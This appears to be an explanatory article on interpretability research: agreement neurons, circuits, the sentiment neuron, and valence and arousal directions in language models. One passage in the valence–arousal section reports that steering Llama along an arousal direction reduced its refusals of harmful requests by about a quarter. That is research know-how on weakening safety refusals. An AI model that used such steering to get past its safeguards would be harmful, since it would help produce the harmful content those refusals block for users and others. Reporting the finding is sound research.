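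Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. They were the only units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance (50%) when the two nouns differed in number.

Lakretz and colleagues could also explain how these units work. Each has a memory cell $C$, which the network updates at every word:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t$$

Here $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new value that the current word suggests. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value stays, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new value enters. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that at "keys" the plural unit has $f = 0$, $i = 1$ and a new value of −0.9, so the cell holds −0.9. If the gates are at $f = 0.95$ and $i = 0.05$ when "cabinet" suggests +0.8, the cell moves only to −0.815, and the plural survives. (These values are invented, but the real gates follow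 this pattern.)

A third unit, 1150, helps to set the gates. Lakretz and colleagues found it separately, by looking for units that predict how many phrases are still open at each word. Its activity stays positive from the subject to its verb, even if another noun and verb come in between, and then drops. Its connections to the number units are among the strongest those units receive, and push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. This evidence comes from the weights as well as the activations, so it supports a claim about how the network computes agreement. But removing unit 1150 alone did not reduce accuracy to chance, so other units must also help to control the gates.

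The network could still handle agreement in short sentences after losing either number unit because it has a second way to track number. Ten other units hold the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. Removing them hurt performance on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten units did. When the network chose the wrong verb, units 776 and 988, which carry number over long distances, usually still held the right number, so the ten short-range units may have caused the error.

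### Ranking the units of seven transformers

An attention head can copy information directly from the subject, so a transformer does not need such memory cells. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues searched for grammar units in transformers with a method from brain research. Neuroscientists locate the areas that process faces by comparing the brain's responses to faces and to other objects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared seven models' responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using BLiMP's 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 phenomena. The models had 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights.

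They recorded the size of every residual-stream unit's activation, ignoring its sign, at the last token of each sentence. Welch's t-test then compares a unit's average on the grammatical sentences, $\bar{a}_g$, with its average on the ungrammatical ones, $\bar{a}_u$:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_g - \bar{a}_u}{\sqrt{s_g^2/n_g + s_u^2/n_u}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of sentences. If a unit averages 1.2 on 500 grammatical sentences and 1.0 on 500 ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both, $t$ is about 4. For each phenomenon, the researchers kept the 1% of units with the highest $t$, which is 768 of 76,800 in GPT2-XL.

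This choice affects which units the test can find. A unit that responds to errors gets a negative $t$ and is excluded. The last token often comes after the verb, so the test may also select units that reflect an error the model has already processed, rather than units that help it predict the verb. Units like 776 and 988 act earlier in the sentence.

When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ranked the units separately on two halves of the sentence pairs, 63 to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon. Two random samples, each containing 1% of the units, would overlap by about 1%. The overlap was similar (1.03%) in a control that used only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random. Units selected with BLiMP also overlapped more than expected by chance with units selected using three other sets of sentences.

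### Consistent units with small effects

To test whether the models use these units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues set them to zero and measured accuracy on pairs they had not used for the selection. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 4.1 |
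| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9 |
| Falcon3-3B | 5.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.7 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points. Phenomena with more consistent units did not show significantly larger drops.

High consistency shows only that the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can be read from these units. If an error changes thousands of units slightly, the top 1% can be the same every time while the other 99% still contain enough information for the model to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The units may also respond to the error too late to affect the verb. Accuracy can also miss smaller effects, because a pair counts as wrong only if the ungrammatical sentence becomes the more probable one. DeepSeek's result of 0.8 points is consistent with any of these explanations.

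The larger drops are also hard to interpret. Removing the top 5% of units lowered accuracy by 15.2 points, but removing a random 5% lowered it by 12.7, so most of that damage was not specific to grammar. The researchers also replaced the top 1% with an average activation instead of zero, which lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 5.8 for random units. But they used a single average over all units and layers, which was almost exactly zero in five of the seven models, so this check largely repeated the first experiment. A better control would remove the units selected for one phenomenon and test the model on another.

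Part of the problem may be the choice of residual-stream units, since their individual coordinates need not represent anything. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, applied the same t-test to several kinds of unit in small bilingual GPT-2 models. Removing the selected residual-stream units did about as much damage as removing random ones. Removing selected MLP neurons and coordinates inside the attention part lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units of the same kinds. This is still a small effect for removing 5% of these units.

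### What different kinds of agreement share

In English, a verb agrees with its subject, a determiner with its noun ("those horses"), and an anaphor with the word it refers back to ("Katherine can't help herself"). Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the selected units for all 2,211 pairs of phenomena, averaging the overlap over the seven models.

On average, two determiner–noun phenomena shared 69% of their units, compared with 40% for two subject–verb agreement phenomena and 23% for two anaphor phenomena. Phenomena from different categories among these three shared 15 to 23% of their units, while agreement phenomena shared 6 to 8% with phenomena from other areas of grammar. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Phenomena in some traditional categories, such as quantifiers, shared hardly any units, although each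 had its own consistent set. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models have no general grammar units but that agreement forms a real category within them.

A further control makes that conclusion less certain. The researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. They then selected the units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that this is below the 15 to 23% that different kinds of agreement share, and infer that the agreement units mainly reflect grammar. But 13.3% is only about 2 points below that range and well above the 6 to 8% overlap with other grammatical phenomena, so some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word.

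The overlap also does not show whether the model uses the shared units for agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe this part of their work as mainly correlational and call for experiments on how much the shared units contribute to agreement. In a separate search of what the attention and MLP parts write to the residual stream, they found agreement units mostly in the MLP output. The units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers.

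### Agreement units across languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma with Russian and Chinese sentence pairs. The units were again consistent. On average, 66% recurred in Russian and 82% in Chinese, compared with 83% in English. In both Russian and Chinese, some kinds of agreement again formed the most coherent categories, but others did not stand out.

Agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by 10.0% on average, while those for Chinese and English overlapped by only 2.2%, close to the 1% expected by chance. The languages also differ in what has to agree. Russian verbs change with the subject, as English verbs do, while the Chinese tests cover pronouns and classifiers, the words that link a number to a noun.

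To see whether similar languages share more units, the researchers compared sentence pairs testing subject–verb agreement in number in 90 languages. The overlap between two languages ranged from none, as for Tamil and Breton, to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar grammar shared more units. But related languages such as Czech and Serbo-Croatian also share many words and word endings, so grammar may not be the only reason.

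Issam and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing every model on the same English sentences. Each model learned one of 15 first languages and English, which was either present from the start or added after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps. They then counted how many English grammar neurons each pair of models shared, using untrained networks to account for chance overlap.

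The similarity of the models' first languages made no significant difference to how many English grammar neurons they shared when English was present from the start. When English was added later, models whose first languages had more similar grammar shared more of these neurons. The correlation between grammatical distance and overlap was −0.23 to −0.26, so it explains only about 5 to 7% of the variation in rank. Some of the effect may come from similar first languages sharing an alphabet.

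The selected neurons also changed with the context. For English sentences on their own, most were in the middle of the 12-layer network, around layers 5 to 7. When Issam and colleagues put a translation into the first language before each sentence, the peak moved to layers 10 and 11. Neurons selected from isolated sentences may therefore not be selected when the same sentences appear in a longer text. With the translation present, removing neurons selected in both settings did more than twice as much damage as removing the same number selected only with the translation.

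### From lists of units to circuits

A list of units does not show which ones respond to the subject or how they influence the verb. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues therefore looked for circuits made of SAE latents. Their agreement circuits for Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2B had fewer than 250 nodes each, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026).

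Patching every latent or neuron separately would take far too many runs of the model, so researchers estimate the effects. They take two inputs, $x$ ("The parents") and $x'$ ("The parent"), and measure $m$, the logit difference between the right verb form and the wrong one. The estimated effect of a component with activation $v$ is

$$\text{attribution}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

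The gradient $\partial m/\partial v$ is the rate at which $m$ changes when $v$ changes slightly. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "parents" and 0.5 after "parent", and the gradient is 0.3, the neuron contributes about 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 to the preference for "are". One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. *Sparse Feature Circuits* keeps the components whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, then filters the connections between them in the same way, according to its project page.

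The estimate can be wrong because the gradient may change between 0.5 and 2.0. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two values. Another, relevance patching (RelP), fixes some quantities, including the attention shares and the scaling of the residual stream, at their values for the current input, which makes the rest of the calculation simple enough for a single backward pass. *RelP* (2025) used this method to find agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* learns which latents to keep instead of ranking them by estimated effect, and reports smaller circuits.

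Arora and colleagues compared latents with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence from Marks and colleagues:

| Kind of sentence | Input | Right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

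They selected the components with the highest attribution scores on 300 pairs of inputs, and tested the circuit on 40 others. To test it, they replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how much of the logit difference remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the whole model, 3.7 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for "nothing", faithfulness is 3.3/3.6, or 0.92. For the second measure, completeness, they set the neurons in the circuit to their average activations and left the others unchanged. A good circuit scores close to 1 on faithfulness and close to 0 on completeness, because the rest of the model can't perform the task without it.

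With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. This is a very small share of the total, since the model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each and the count treats a neuron at each token as a separate node.

Neurons did about as well as the latents of autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, latents still did slightly better, but RelP closed that gap. Using neurons also avoids the need to train an autoencoder or deal with the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct.

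In the circuit for sentence openings like "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons at the subject and the following preposition are mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. Neuron 4,140 in layer 17, for example, fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the circuit contains mostly neurons from the last few layers that are associated with the verb's number. Automatic descriptions would have been a poor guide to these roles. The description of neuron 4,140's positive activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories", and Arora and colleagues recognised the plural pattern only by looking at the examples that activated the neuron most.

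The model must carry the grammatical number from "secretaries" to "cars", and only attention heads can do that. The test of the neuron circuit left the heads running, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. RelP also holds the attention shares fixed, so its scores leave out any neuron that helps a head find the subject. This may matter little in these tests, where each kind of sentence has the subject in a fixed place, but it could matter in ordinary text.

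*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* follows agreement in Pythia-1b through training and describes a complete circuit from subject to prediction, including the attention heads. This circuit accounts for most of the model's agreement behaviour. During training, it comes to use fewer neurons, and a different head becomes the main carrier of grammatical number. An agreement circuit found at one stage of training may therefore not describe the same model later.

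Circuits with few neurons can still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%. They say a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Editing two neurons in BERT

If a few neurons hold grammatical number, changing them should change the model's grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested this with existing methods for locating and editing facts. They asked BERT to fill in the determiner in sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", where "those" is right and "that" is wrong.

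They scored each neuron with integrated gradients and adjusted the threshold until two to five neurons remained, so the short list partly reflects the method. The recurrence of the same two neurons is stronger evidence for localisation. Across 283 combinations of determiner and noun, one neuron appeared whenever the answer was "these" or "those" and never when it was "this" or "that". Another appeared in most singular cases and no plural ones.

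Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" and "both" less probable and most singular ones more probable, although the search had used only four determiners. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before a plural but does not require one ("scattered rioting" is fine). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

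These shifts in probability rarely changed BERT's choice. Editing the neurons lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.8% on the original type of sentence, and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three related types. The two neurons also seem specific to choosing the determiner. When BERT had to choose the noun instead, as between "that grocery store" and "that grocery stores", the search found dozens of other neurons.

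Niu and colleagues also tried ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. They changed GPT-2 XL so that it continued "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model made the same error after "The authors near the dancers" but still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". The edit had linked "is" to "the authors" and left agreement with other plural subjects intact.

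## Detecting sentiment with one neuron or one direction

A network could record whether a text is positive or negative as a single number, so sentiment may well have its own component. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that seemed to record sentiment.

### A neuron trained on Amazon reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had one layer of 4,096 units, read the text one character at a time, and learned only to predict the next character. Its training data had no labels marking reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

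They then ran the frozen network on labelled sentences and trained a linear classifier on the values of its units after the last character. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier matched the earlier record with 232 labelled examples, while the earlier record had taken 6,920.

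The classifier's training penalised large coefficients, and it ended up relying on surprisingly few units. A threshold on just one of them gave 92.30% accuracy on longer film reviews from IMDB, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes a second network, trained with nearly the same settings, whose best unit reached 92.42%, so the result was not unique to the first network.

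The neuron also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues held the neuron at +1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it produced "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. Radford and colleagues gave sample reviews but no score, so the evidence shows that the neuron influences tone but not how reliably.

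Radford and colleagues left open why sentiment ended up in one unit. Knowing the tone of a review helps to predict its next words, and the gates of this kind of network act on each unit separately, which may make a single unit more likely to represent a concept. The result was partly specific to reviews of products and films. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy improved little after about ten labelled examples, and with all 598,000 examples the classifier was slightly worse than one that counted short word sequences.

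### Classifying sentiment without the neuron

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest used the published network to train new classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
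| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on the Stanford sentences accuracy rises slightly. The neuron alone comes close to the accuracy of the full set of units only on IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim. On the other three datasets, it is about 3 points worse. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron. Comparing 100 units with one is uneven, but the result shows that information about sentiment is available throughout the network.

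They then tested how much the end of a text matters. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence reduced the full classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 52.2%, and adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.2%. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, accuracy held up with one extra word but fell to 50 to 53% with ten. A classifier trained on the average of each unit over the whole text stayed at about 89% on the Stanford sentences with either word added.

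These results overturn the claim that one neuron holds almost all the sentiment information. They don't affect the claim that the neuron predicts sentiment well by itself, or the finding that it influences generated text, because Donnelly and Roegiest never changed the network while it was running. For the same reason, their deletion does not show that the network could work without the neuron. The neuron was still active while the network processed the text, so the other 4,095 units may have picked up sentiment information from it. The sensitivity to the last word fits Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment. This sensitivity makes the network's final state a poor summary of a text whose last words differ in tone from the rest.

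### Finding a direction in a transformer

The residual stream of a transformer has no gates that act on single coordinates, so a search for sentiment there has to allow for any direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for one in GPT-2 small and several Pythia models. They filled a template with positive or negative words, as in "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and recorded the vectors at the adjectives. They then derived a direction in five ways:

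- The mean difference runs from the average vector of the negative adjectives to that of the positive ones.
- K-means splits the vectors into two clusters without using labels, and the direction joins the two centres.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the line along which the vectors vary most, also without labels.
- A linear probe learns to separate the two groups, and its coefficients give the direction.
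- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction by swapping values along it.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of these five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues regard all five as noisy approximations of one direction. That is reasonable, although two directions with a similarity of 0.73 share only about half of their squared length (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

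To test whether the model uses the direction, they swapped the values along it between a positive and a negative text in one layer of Pythia-1.4b. They did this for template sentences with new adjectives and for 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford treebank, all of which the model had classified correctly. The table shows how often the swap reversed the model's answer in each method's best layer.

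| Direction | Template sentences reversed | Treebank phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

On real reviews, the DAS direction reversed about three times as many answers as any other direction, so similar directions can have very different effects. DAS may have come closest to what the model uses, or it may have exploited a pathway that is inactive on normal text. Its success on reviews unlike the training sentences is evidence against simple overfitting, but does not show which explanation is right.

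In the next test, Tigges and colleagues had Pythia-2.8b label treebank reviews, kept the correctly labelled reviews that contained a comma, and removed the DAS direction from every token at every layer. The logit difference between the right and wrong labels fell by 71%, and accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%. Random directions are a weak control, but the drop in accuracy is too large to dismiss for that reason.

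### How a comma comes to hold sentiment

When Tigges and colleagues deleted the direction only at commas, the logit difference and accuracy each fell by 18%. Deleting it everywhere lowered them by 71% and 38%, so commas account for about a quarter of the effect on the logit difference and nearly half of the effect on accuracy. Replacing the commas' whole vectors with the average comma vector lowered them by about as much as deleting the one direction at commas (17% and 19%), so sentiment seems to be most of what the commas contribute to this task.

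In "John hates parties, and avoids them", the comma has no sentiment of its own, but it is the first token after the opening clause, so an attention head there can collect information from both "hates" and "parties". Later tokens can then get John's attitude from the comma instead of from the individual words. Tigges and colleagues call this summarization.

Tigges and colleagues traced how Pythia-2.8b processes sentiment in short stories about two people, John, who hates parties, and another who loves them. Both get an invitation to a gala, and the story ends "John feels very", which the model should continue with "nervous" rather than "excited". Several attention heads at the second "John" and at "feels" attended mainly to the comma after John's opening clause. Other heads then carried the information from those two words to the last token. The researchers did not fully identify which heads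 write the summary to the comma.

They measured how much the summary matters by swapping in the heads' values from a story with the preferences reversed. They kept the attention shares fixed, because otherwise the heads might have attended to other tokens. Swapping both phrases, including their commas, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Swapping only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%.

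The summaries became more important with distance. In a version where each preference ended with a period, the periods had 0.29 times the effect of the words before them. After the researchers inserted 22 tokens of irrelevant text, such as a description of John's hat, the periods had 1.15 times the effect of the words.

OpenAI's recurrent network had behaved similarly. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the sentiment neuron's value moved towards negative at "lost" and further at the end of the sentence. Summary tokens might also help explain why deleting certain vectors in BERT's last layers harms sentiment classification.

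Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on logic questions, then set vectors to zero either at the periods and question marks or everywhere else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in a Gemma model. Sentiment may behave differently from these questions about facts and rules, but the comma results from Pythia may not hold for every model. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report that deleting commas and small words such as articles from the text itself also lowers scores on general benchmarks. That test cannot separate the information stored at a comma from the help the comma gives in reading the sentence.

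### From the word to the phrase

A token's sentiment score is the dot product $h \cdot u$ of its vector $h$ with the sentiment direction $u$. The following example uses invented two-coordinate vectors and $u = (0.8, 0.6)$.

| Token measured | Vector in an early layer | Score | Vector in a later layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" in "it was good" | (3, 1) | 3.0 | (3.5, 2) | 4.0 |
| "good" in "it was not good" | (3, 1) | 3.0 | (−1, −2) | −2.0 |
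| "terrible" in "it was terrible" | (−4, −1) | −3.8 | (−5, 0) | −4.0 |

In the early layer, "good" has the same score with and without "not", because the score reflects only the word's own valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is). For the later layer to represent "not good", the layers in between have to add (−4, −3) to the vector for "good". This moves the score from 3.0 to −2.0, which is negative but less so than the score for "terrible". A researcher who found the direction from single adjectives and read it only in the early layer would detect positive words without accounting for negation.

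Tigges and colleagues saw this change in GPT-2 small. In 27 examples such as "You never fail", they compared the negated word's score after the first layer with its score after the tenth. The sign changed in 96% of cases with the K-means direction and in 78 to 100% with the other methods. The researchers also found neurons that combine a negation with the word it applies to. One in layer 3 fires on "hesitate" in "I would not hesitate". It gets part of its input from a head in layer 1 that attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". A neuron in layer 6 fires on "but" after "not bad". The researchers chose these individual examples because the neurons' outputs line up with the sentiment direction, and they did not measure how much of the reversal such neurons produce.

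*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also places negation in the middle of this model, in a few heads of layers 4 to 6, but its evidence is less consistent. Ablating the heads weakened the model's response to negation on sentences built from the researchers' own templates, but slightly strengthened it on an outside test set.

The most detailed account of larger models concerns facts. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models might suppress amphibians among the possible answers, or they might build a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours other animals. Zhou and colleagues found evidence of both, in three steps:

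1. Heads in the early layers bring "not" to the negated word. By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly whether the word was negated.
2. Heads around layer 14 of Llama carry the combined meaning to the last token. For more than 80% of prompts, the output of these middle layers favoured words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". For more than 30%, it also suppressed words related to the negated concept.
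3. MLPs from about layer 17 onwards raise the probability of a specific answer.

Despite this, Llama answered only 50.5% of the negated prompts correctly, compared with 95.2% of the others. Some attention heads in the later layers promoted the answer that would be right without "not". When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention to earlier words from a given layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to as much as 67.8%. A model can therefore process "not" correctly and still give the wrong answer. The prompts in this study contain no praise or blame, so the heads that turn "good" into "not good" may be different.

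*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compared how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents statements about feeling and not feeling an emotion. At the emotion word, both had similar scores in early layers, but by the late layers the score for the negated emotion had dropped to near zero. On a positive–negative scale, it might have become strongly negative instead. A score near zero makes sense for a direction that stands for one emotion, since someone who is not happy isn't necessarily sad.

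### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (the degree of activation). Joy and relief are both pleasant, but joy has higher arousal. A direction for positive and negative sentiment captures only valence.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for valence and arousal directions in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Using 211,225 texts labelled with 27 emotions, the researchers computed a vector for each emotion by subtracting the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts labelled with that emotion. They then asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal, and used the main directions of variation among the 27 vectors to fit one direction to each set of ratings.

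In Llama, the direction of greatest variation correlated with valence at 0.89, while no single direction correlated with arousal above 0.54. Combining several directions raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but a good fit is easy to get with several directions and only 27 emotions. A better test is the 44,728 English words with human ratings that played no part in the fit. Across these words, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal, which means the arousal direction explains about 5% of the variation in the arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends more on context, which an isolated word lacks.

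They also added the directions to Llama's activations while it generated text. Pushing valence up or down changed the text's rated valence by about 0.75 points on a five-point scale. Raising arousal increased rated arousal by 0.50 points with almost no effect on valence. Pushing valence either way also increased the text's arousal, so the two were not fully separated.

Arousal had effects that a sentiment direction would not have captured. At a moderate strength, raising arousal reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%, while steering along random directions had almost no effect. Sun and colleagues argue that this is largely because words that begin refusals, such as "can't", lie towards low valence and low arousal, so steering the other way makes them less likely.

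Valence and arousal also appear in a much larger set of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions and averaged its activations to get a vector for each emotion. The direction along which these vectors varied most accounted for 26% of their variation and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81. The next direction accounted for 15% and correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. The remaining 59% or so lies along other directions.

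Open models give similar results for valence. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. Gemma represents valence in its early layers, while Apertus builds it up gradually through its late layers, so the depth to examine varies by model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the emotions lie on a curved shape, but that straight directions approximate it well.

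*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) notes that valence, though not arousal, is one of the main directions of variation even in simple word vectors that ignore context. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise consider the geometry of their emotion vectors unsurprising and treat it as a check on the vectors. Their stronger evidence is that adding the vectors changes the model's behaviour, including which of two activities it says it would prefer. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) traces the expression of emotions to particular neurons and attention heads. Adjusting these produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases, more than prompting or adding a direction did.

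### Whether one direction is enough

One direction accounts for most of how Pythia-2.8b labels short English reviews as positive or negative. Adding a second or third dimension did not help. When DAS was used to make swaps between real reviews in Pythia-1.4b, one dimension reversed 53.5% of answers, compared with 49.0% for two and 39.4% for three. But even the best single direction left nearly half of those answers unchanged, and it does not distinguish anger from sadness.

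A single direction also leaves out most of what changes when a text goes from negative to positive. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) described good and bad outcomes for 221 events, such as a changed restaurant reservation, in four tones, including formal and casual, and for four audiences, including children and specialists. For each pair, they subtracted the negative text's vector from the positive text's, then averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction.

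In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference for new events had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with the shared direction. For individual pairs, however, the direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. The average is closer to the shared direction because averaging cancels whatever is particular to a pair. Suppose every difference has a length of 5 along the shared direction and 10 at right angles to it, and the second part points in a random direction for each pair. The shared direction then accounts for 25/125, or 20%, of each pair's squared length. In an average over 100 pairs, the second part shrinks to about 1, and the similarity rises to about 0.98.

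Part of the remainder reflects tone and audience, which Du and colleagues could identify from it better than chance. When they used the tone part to steer Llama, judges chose the steered text as the better match for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and the text kept the intended sentiment in 98.7% of cases. The model represents sentiment differently depending on tone, so one direction is an incomplete description. But steering can change the tone while the sentiment stays the same, which suggests that much of the extra structure represents tone and that the choice between positive and negative depends on little besides the shared direction.

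Even with several directions, accurate probes do not prove that a model uses them. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) projected tweets onto eight emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. Probes using only these eight scores distinguished positive from negative tweets with 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy. But removing the space spanned by the directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random spaces did. On film reviews, the extra drop was below 0.7 points and not statistically significant.

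Khan and colleagues made the random removal change the activations by the same amount as the removal of the emotion space, a stricter control than Tigges and colleagues used. They did this by scaling down the removal of the emotion space where necessary, so some emotional content may have survived. They also intervened at one layer and only on the words of the tweet, while Tigges and colleagues deleted their direction at every token in every layer. By the layer Khan and colleagues chose, attention heads could already have copied the sentiment to the position where the model gives its answer.

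## Stating a rule for a single weight and testing it

A neuron or a sentiment direction combines the effects of many weights. Each MLP neuron in Pythia-70m, for example, takes the 512 numbers of the residual stream as input, each through its own weight. The most detailed map would give each weight its own rule, such as "this weight matters when the current word is a verb of speaking". The correct rules are known in advance only for networks whose weights someone has built from a program, not for ordinary trained networks.

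### Weights compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP is a small language whose instructions mirror the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each token separately, as an MLP does, and others select token positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

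Their main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. The compiler lists these operations and the values they can take, turns the marking into an MLP and the averaging into an attention head, and puts them in successive layers. It gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream and then fills in the weight matrices. Of the finished model's 14 coordinates, 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

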